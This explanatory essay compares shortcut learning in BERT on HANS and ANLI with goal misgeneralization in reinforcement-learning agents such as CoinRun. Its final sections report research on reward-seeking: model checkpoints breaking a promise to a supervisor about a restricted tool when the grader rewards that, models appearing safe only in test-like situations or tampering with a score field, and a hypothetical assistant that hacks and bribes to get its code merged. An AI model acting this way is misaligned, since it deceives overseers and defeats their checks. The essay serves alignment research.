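Samuel Bowman, who helped create SNLI and MNLI, argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that researchers often describe language systems as less capable than they are. He criticizes, for example, the use of adversarially collected test sets, which consist of examples that a chosen model gets wrong. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero, and similar models will also do badly on that test. Because annotators often disagree for good reasons, someone could even build a test on which a careful person scores zero.

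The best-known case in inference is ANLI. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers a short passage and a label and asked them to write a hypothesis with that label that a model would get wrong. The workers saw the model's prediction after each attempt and earned a bonus for every confirmed mistake. In round 1 the model was the larger BERT, and workers had up to five tries per passage. BERT's label differed from the writer's on 30% of attempts, and other workers confirmed real errors on 18% of attempts. BERT therefore gave the intended label about 70% of the time, even though the writers were trying to fool it. It scored 0.0% on the test set because only confirmed errors could be included.

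In round 2, the workers tried to fool a group of RoBERTa models instead. The table shows how much the scores depend on which model the workers targeted. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI and MNLI (the round 1 target) | 0.0% | 28.9% |
| BERT | The same, plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% |
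| RoBERTa | The same, plus round 1 and a fact-checking dataset (the round 2 target) | 68.7% | 19.3% |

The RoBERTa model in the last row beats every other model on round 1 and loses to all of them on round 2. The round 2 result is not good evidence that it is the worst of the four. Nie and colleagues reply that scores below chance are still informative in the later rounds, because workers faced a randomly chosen member of the group on each turn and so must have found weaknesses that several models shared. That is a reasonable point about where RoBERTa's weaknesses lie, but it does not show how common they are.

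Filtering an existing dataset has similar effects. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models in turn to remove easy examples from four datasets. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI validation set, but no model scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of models changed with the choice of filter, and models did especially badly when the filter came from the same pretrained model. Annotators had also disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining examples.

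Bowman and Dahl add that a new model can reach the top of the leaderboard on such tests by making different mistakes from the targeted model, even if it makes just as many. The filter may also remove whole types of example that belong to the task because the targeted model handles them well.

### Does the objection apply to HANS?

McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test three hypotheses and did not select examples according to BERT's answers. BERT's 0% on round 1 of ANLI follows from how Nie and colleagues built the test, but its 0% on HANS's subject-object swaps was a finding that could have come out differently. In later fine-tuning runs, accuracy on the swaps reached 66%. The balanced version of ARCT also avoids this kind of selection, because Niven and Kao included a negated version of every argument, whether or not BERT had got the original right.

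Linzen similarly distinguishes what he calls normative evaluation, which uses examples written by experts to describe how a system should do the task, from adversarial evaluation, which usually targets the weaknesses of one trained model. Bowman cites HANS and ARCT among the results that exposed overly positive claims about language models, and he does not object to either.

The objection still partly applies to HANS's overall scores. McCoy and colleagues chose constructions on which the heuristics fail, including one they had already examined in a pilot study. BERT's 12% average on the non-entailed pairs depends partly on that choice, while results on a single construction depend on it much less. Bowman and Dahl likewise consider expert-written sets useful for diagnosing particular failures but unsuitable as broad benchmarks, because experts tend to favor the phenomena they study.

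The objection applies more directly to the "hard" part of SNLI, which consists of the examples fastText got wrong, so fastText scores zero there by definition.

### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

No experiment on BERT could show that every model of its kind must fail, so the strongest claim needs a more general argument. Bender and Koller offer one. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language:

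M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as recovering the communicative intent behind it, which is what the speaker uses it to convey or achieve. The intent behind "Open the window!", for instance, involves a real window. A model that learns only by predicting text is trained on expressions without the intents behind them. Bender and Koller argue that it therefore cannot learn how the two are related, however much text it gets.

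Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and takes one person's place. It can manage small talk. But when a bear attacks the other person and they ask how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected these words with bears or sticks. Bender and Koller gave a similar request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

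Another of their examples is a model trained on Java programs without any record of what the programs do. They argue that such a model could not work out a program's output, but concede that real collections of code include unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. A learner that could recognize and interpret these tests would have some of the missing information.

Bender and Koller cite HANS and ARCT as warnings against trusting high scores, but their conclusion would be the same if BERT had passed both. Their argument also does not cover the models that failed. They say that inference datasets contain more than form, because the labels specify how the meanings of two sentences are related, and that a model trained on such data might learn some aspects of meaning. So neither BERT's failures on HANS nor RoBERTa's better scores can test the argument.

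Bowman accepts the argument for some common definitions of "meaning", but denies that it predicts how well a model will do on text-only tasks. Under these definitions, a translation system could build a detailed internal model of the world from text, consult it for every sentence, and still be working without meaning. Bender and Koller accept a similar consequence. If a system trained only on unpaired texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, they would conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding.

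Bowman mainly objects to papers that cite Bender and Koller for something other than what they argued. One cites them for the finding that fine-tuned models exploit biased patterns, which is an empirical result about particular models. Another uses their argument to motivate a new method of training language models, although that method still uses only form.

Bender and Koller's one prediction about behavior is that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. This is hard to check on today's leading models because most also learn from images, human ratings or the results of running code. Their argument holds up against Bowman's reply if it is limited to text prediction and uses their definition of meaning, but it does not explain why BERT failed on HANS.

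### Learning language as people do

Linzen, one of the creators of HANS, asks whether models learn and generalize as people do. He estimates that a person hears fewer than 100 million words before adulthood, while BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words and T5, a model from 2019, on about 130 billion. Leaderboards don't account for this difference, so they favor models that can learn from very large amounts of text. Linzen proposes an additional leaderboard on which every model would be pretrained on the same moderately sized body of text. It would use expert-written tests, report scores for each linguistic phenomenon, and forbid fine-tuning on the benchmark.

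He interprets the HANS results as showing that BERT can learn to use syntax for inference if the training signal is strong enough, but defaults to other heuristics when they work. He argues that people start by assuming that any language task calls for syntax, and that it would probably be difficult to convince them to ignore it. Research on shallow reading suggests that this is too generous to people, who sometimes rely on plausibility instead. But the contrast still holds if people have a stronger tendency to use syntax than BERT does.

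Firestone's distinction does not undermine this position, since Linzen grants that BERT has the capacity and criticizes only what it tends to learn. But a tendency can change from one model to the next, and Bowman's other main complaint is that researchers forget this.

### Old failures and new models

Bowman's main example is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They added misleading sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, and the best systems of the time did far worse. Bowman compares one of those systems with two later ones using F1 scores, which here measure how well the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

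| System | Year | Ordinary SQuAD | First altered set | Second altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On the first altered set, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 in two years. XLNet still lost 20 points when the misleading sentences were present, but the weakness was much smaller than the 2017 paper would suggest.

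Linzen's 2020 paper cites Jia and Liang to support the claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably, and unlike people, on unfamiliar kinds of data. Bowman objects that the systems Jia and Liang tested in 2017 had none of the pretraining that current ones had. The criticism is fair, but Linzen's sentence also cites HANS, which did test BERT and was only about a year and a half old.

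Analyses often lag behind model releases. In a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference, Bowman found that five studied only BERT and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. He acknowledges that good analysis takes time, but says many of the methods would have worked on newer models with little change. Testing newer models could have produced very different results. On one test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa scored 96%.

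Bowman thinks such underclaiming does practical harm. A company that finds a system useful will not trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their correct warnings that it is biased. Underestimating current systems also makes it harder to prepare for the risks of more capable ones. He therefore suggests that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

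Bowman's examples of progress are benchmark scores, so the objection to BERT's scores applies to them too. DeBERTa's 96% is good evidence that not all such models have to fail that test as BERT did, but it does not establish that DeBERTa understands the sentences. Weaknesses found in older models can also persist in newer ones, as GPT-4's errors on the subsequence pairs in HANS show.

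## The comparison with goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization is a failure much like BERT's that AI safety researchers study in reinforcement learning agents, which learn to act by trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In a new situation, the trained agent still acts competently but pursues an unintended goal that also fit its training. In the standard example, a video game character trained to collect a coin at the end of each level still runs to the end when the coin is somewhere else.

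### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization for agents trained on a reward R and then placed in a changed environment. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward there because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′. If it no longer does anything sensible, that is a capability failure.

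Their formal test compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through the environment:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal. The right side is its probability if the agent is a "device", which follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. If the inequality holds on average and the reward is low, the agent counts as misgeneralizing its goal. Langosco and colleagues tested this on computer-generated paths through a grid. Paths that headed for the goal's old location had a negative log probability of 14.1 for a goal-directed agent and 30 for a device, so they were far more probable under the goal-directed explanation. Random wandering that sometimes joined a memorized route scored 72 for a goal-directed agent and 69 for a device, so it was more probable under the device explanation. The calculation quickly becomes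 impractical in larger environments.

The term comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which defines it for any learning system. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the model represents that goal internally. A model is capable of a task if, compared with learning from scratch, it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, such as fine-tuning on a small amount of data. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in a new setting but its behavior there is consistent with a different task.

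Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization, where the training feedback is correct but fits more than one goal, from specification gaming, where the feedback itself is wrong. MNLI is closer to goal misgeneralization, because its main fault with respect to HANS is that few of its pairs contradict the overlap heuristic, not that those pairs are mislabeled.

### CoinRun

The game comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this kind, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*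 (2025) retells the example and points out that the reward was not at fault, because the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin.

Langosco and colleagues plot how often this happened but don't state the rate. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that moved or jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%, so most of the trained agent's successes are what one would expect from bumping into the coin on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the extra 3.63 percentage points probably come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, their agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

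The 41% includes levels where the agent died or got stuck, so it is not quite a rate of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues count only levels where the agent reaches the end without the coin, and compare the result with how often it would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin less often, so the coin may have had some effect on its route.

"Run right" is also only one possible description of what the agent learned. It could have been heading for the wall at the end, which was next to the coin in every training level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent's actions were therefore tied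 to moving right and its reward estimates to the wall, rather than to the coin.

### CoinRun beside HANS

The two experiments have the same design:

| | CoinRun | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | Go to the coin | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis follows |
| Shortcut | Go right | Answer "entailment" if the premise contains every word of the hypothesis |
| Training | The two rules agree in every level | The shortcut is right for 89% of the MNLI pairs it applies to |
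| Test | Move the coin | Use pairs with complete overlap where the hypothesis does not follow |
| Result | Coin collected in 59% of levels, against 55.5% for a crude policy | 12% correct on average, in BERT's original run |

An agent that always runs to the right earns full reward in the training levels as long as it survives, so its training score does not indicate which of the two rules it learned. Accuracy on MNLI is only slightly better at indicating which rule a BERT model learned.

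The two cases differ, though, in whether the training data contained evidence against the shortcut. The CoinRun agent had no training levels in which the coin mattered more than the end of the level, so it is hard to call its choice a mistake given the information it had. MNLI does contain a few hundred pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic. Langosco and colleagues ran another experiment that is closer to the MNLI case, in which they trained an agent to find cheese placed at random within a region near the top right corner of a maze. The corner was an imperfect guide to the cheese, but the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

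Shah and colleagues give another example with informative training data. Their agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters are nearly always around, so collecting shields is useful. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroys all the monsters and then keeps collecting shields, even though this means collecting fewer apples. It had been rewarded only for apples, but preferring shields had reduced its reward little in the short episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

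A small number of counterexamples helps in both settings. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels, and Min and colleagues fixed BERT's errors on subject-object swaps by adding a few hundred sentence pairs. Both groups already knew which shortcut the counterexamples had to contradict.

### Can a classifier have a goal?

BERT has no goal in any ordinary sense. It receives two sentences and produces a label, and that label has no effect on the next pair. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't apply, because a single label is not a path through an environment. They write that capability and goal failures are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the distinction is roughly between knowing how the environment works and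 knowing what earns reward.

Shah and colleagues' definition is looser, and one of their examples is a language model trained without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues about expressions such as "j + o − 6". In each, the computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then gave the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate "6 + 2", it replied "What's 6?" before answering. This behavior was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question first, and so were all ten dialogues.

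BERT's behavior on HANS is consistent with a goal in this thin sense. In the original run, it gave the heuristics' answer on about 93% of pairs. However, Shah and colleagues want the substitute task to be non-trivial. On HANS the heuristics always give the answer "entailment", so a model that ignored its input and always gave that answer would match them perfectly. The case for a substitute task therefore depends on other data, such as the SNLI results, where BERT recognized fewer entailments as word overlap fell.

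Calling a fine-tuned BERT model's shortcut a "goal" adds little to calling it a "rule". Saying that the CoinRun agent has the goal of heading right helps predict its behavior, because it will probably find a way past a new obstacle. BERT has no comparable flexibility in how it reaches a label.

### Did BERT keep its competence?

The CoinRun agent is visibly competent even as it fails, because it still jumps over obstacles on its way to the wrong place. A wrong label from BERT shows, at most, skill at detecting repeated words, which is not the skill that inference requires.

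Shah and colleagues judge a model's capability by how quickly it recovers. BERT recovered quickly on subject-object swaps, which suggests it could handle them all along, but it did not recover on non-entailed passives even with three times as many added pairs. By this test, its errors on swaps would count as goal misgeneralization and its errors on passives as a capability failure, even though both consist of answering "entailment" to the same kind of pair.

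This evidence is incomplete because Min and colleagues started again from the pretrained weights instead of tuning the model that had failed. Shah and colleagues' definition of capability also requires a comparison with learning from scratch, for instance by using the same pairs to train a model with no pretraining. They describe the definition as provisional, and a model that needs new examples to use a skill is at best a borderline case of having kept it.

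The same test gives a mixed result for CoinRun. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary method called ACE to infer two possible rewards, one for the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. A person could pick the correct one from two sample images. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million for the standard agent, and collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. This is a clear improvement for so little training, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The lead researcher's company owns ACE, so an independent test would be useful.

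### Why a competent agent can do more harm

Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit colored spheres in a particular order, alongside an expert that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner and did far worse than a policy that moved at random, even though its inputs included its falling reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, and the agent lost much less reward.

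BERT's score of zero on subject-object swaps is also worse than guessing, but each error is only one wrong label. A wrong label can do damage, as when a moderation system removes a post that condemns hatred, but the classifier does not then choose further actions that make the damage worse. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incompetent agent only risks accidents.

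Greater ability may therefore make an agent's failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a learned estimate of reward. If the estimate is biased, a better model of the environment helps the agent plan more competently toward the wrong goal. On HANS, by contrast, longer pretraining generally helped, since RoBERTa did much better than BERT on the overlap pairs.

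For more powerful systems, the argument rests on hypothetical cases. In one of Shah and colleagues' stories, a programming assistant has learned to get people to click "merge" on its code rather than to write good code. For a long time, both goals lead to the same behavior. Once the assistant can hack into other computers, it steals money and bribes people to click. The researchers call the story implausible as written but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. Many of their real examples were designed to produce goal misgeneralization, so they are weak evidence of how often it would arise by itself.

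### Who has made the comparison?

McCoy and colleagues did not present HANS as a case of goal misgeneralization, a term that came into use later. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization with a similar problem in supervised learning. They call both "a form of competent misgeneralization" and cite Geirhos and colleagues on shortcuts, but they don't discuss HANS or BERT. Shah and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as part of a wider problem that includes spurious correlations, with image classification as their example. Neither McCoy's group nor Langosco's drew the specific parallel between CoinRun and HANS, which is an inference from their two experiments.

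Path dependence links the BERT results to goal misgeneralization more directly. It is the degree to which incidental details of training, such as the random seed, affect the trained model. A contributor to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, cited McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERT runs as evidence of path dependence in behavior but not in loss. Shah and colleagues' account allows for such variation, since they attribute whether a model learns an intended or an unintended function partly to inductive bias and partly to chance. In CoinRun, inductive bias seems to have mattered more, because Langosco and colleagues found the same behavior with several seeds.

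Robert Kirk (2023), in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, extended the results on mode connectivity to larger models. There is often no straight path of low loss between BERT models fine-tuned on the same task, but there is one between RoBERTa models and, according to a less rigorous study, between T5 models. Kirk attributed the difference to longer pretraining, which brought RoBERTa and T5 closer to convergence, the point where further training changes little. The largest language models of the time went through their data only once and were far from convergence, so Kirk expected them to behave like BERT, with different fine-tuning runs relying on different mechanisms. If so, developers could not use the training procedure alone to predict how a model will generalize, and might have to examine its internal workings.

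Kirk wrote the post in about two hours and ran no experiments. The number of passes through the data may be a poor measure of how close a model is to convergence, because BERT made about 40 passes through its pretraining text and is still Kirk's example of a model far from it. If the total amount of pretraining matters more, the largest models could resemble RoBERTa instead. Kirk similarly suggests that LLaMA, which is smaller than GPT-3 but had more training data, might fine-tune more consistently.

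### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Work published in 2026 applies the logic of challenge sets to a shortcut that no ordinary test sentence can isolate. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, scores a language model's answers and rewards it accordingly. The model could learn to do what its developers intend, or it could learn reward-seeking, which means doing whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

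Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, and in a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, make them diverge by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents state that the grader rewards a feature *f* while the developer prefers its opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the copies show the feature:

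grader gap = rate(*f* when the grader rewards it and the developer does not) − rate(*f* when the developer prefers it and the grader does not)

Højmark and colleagues need the conflict because a model's response to a belief about the grader alone would be ambiguous. A model that adopts a coding style after learning that the grader likes it may have inferred that users like it too. They also avoid stating the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model may recognize a test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want to see. That was not a concern when testing BERT on HANS.

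In one test, a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it cannot finish its task without the tool. The models tested were OpenAI o3 checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a run without safety training.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
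| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied by evaluation. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models trained to please a known party, and the method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on its tasks. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

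The results describe unreleased checkpoints. The LessWrong user vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

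Reward-seeking is a narrower idea than taking a shortcut because it involves representing a grader, which neither BERT nor the CoinRun agent needs to do to take its shortcut. Alexander Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on its programming tests but refrains because it expects a grader to notice, so it behaves as intended for the wrong reason. Reward-seeking is therefore harder to train away than the overlap heuristic. Min and colleagues could write sentences on which overlap gave the wrong label, but a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets full reward on every example the grader scores.

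Other researchers are studying why training makes such traits more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread, so that developers can act on the cause. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a similar account from the Price equation of evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average frequency as

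Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here *z* is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, *w* is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability, and w̄ is the average of *w*. Suppose half of a model's answers have the trait, and training multiplies the probability of each answer by 1.1 if it has the trait and by 0.9 if it doesn't. The covariance of *w* and *z* is 0.05 and w̄ is 1, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 55%, whether or not the trait was the reason for the reward. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely matched how language models changed during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning could strengthen the overlap heuristic in BERT for a similar reason, because the heuristic usually agrees with the correct label. However, BERT learns from labels, not from sampled answers.

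Ordinary scores may not reveal these shortcuts. In four controlled environments, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models learned to appear safe only in test-like situations or to alter a score field they could access. In some cases, their normal performance held steady or improved as the shortcut spread.

More varied training, the usual remedy for BERT and CoinRun, might even encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches this conclusion in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Working out what the grader rewards can increase reward in every training environment, whereas word overlap helps only with sentence pairs and running right helps only in levels that end on the right.
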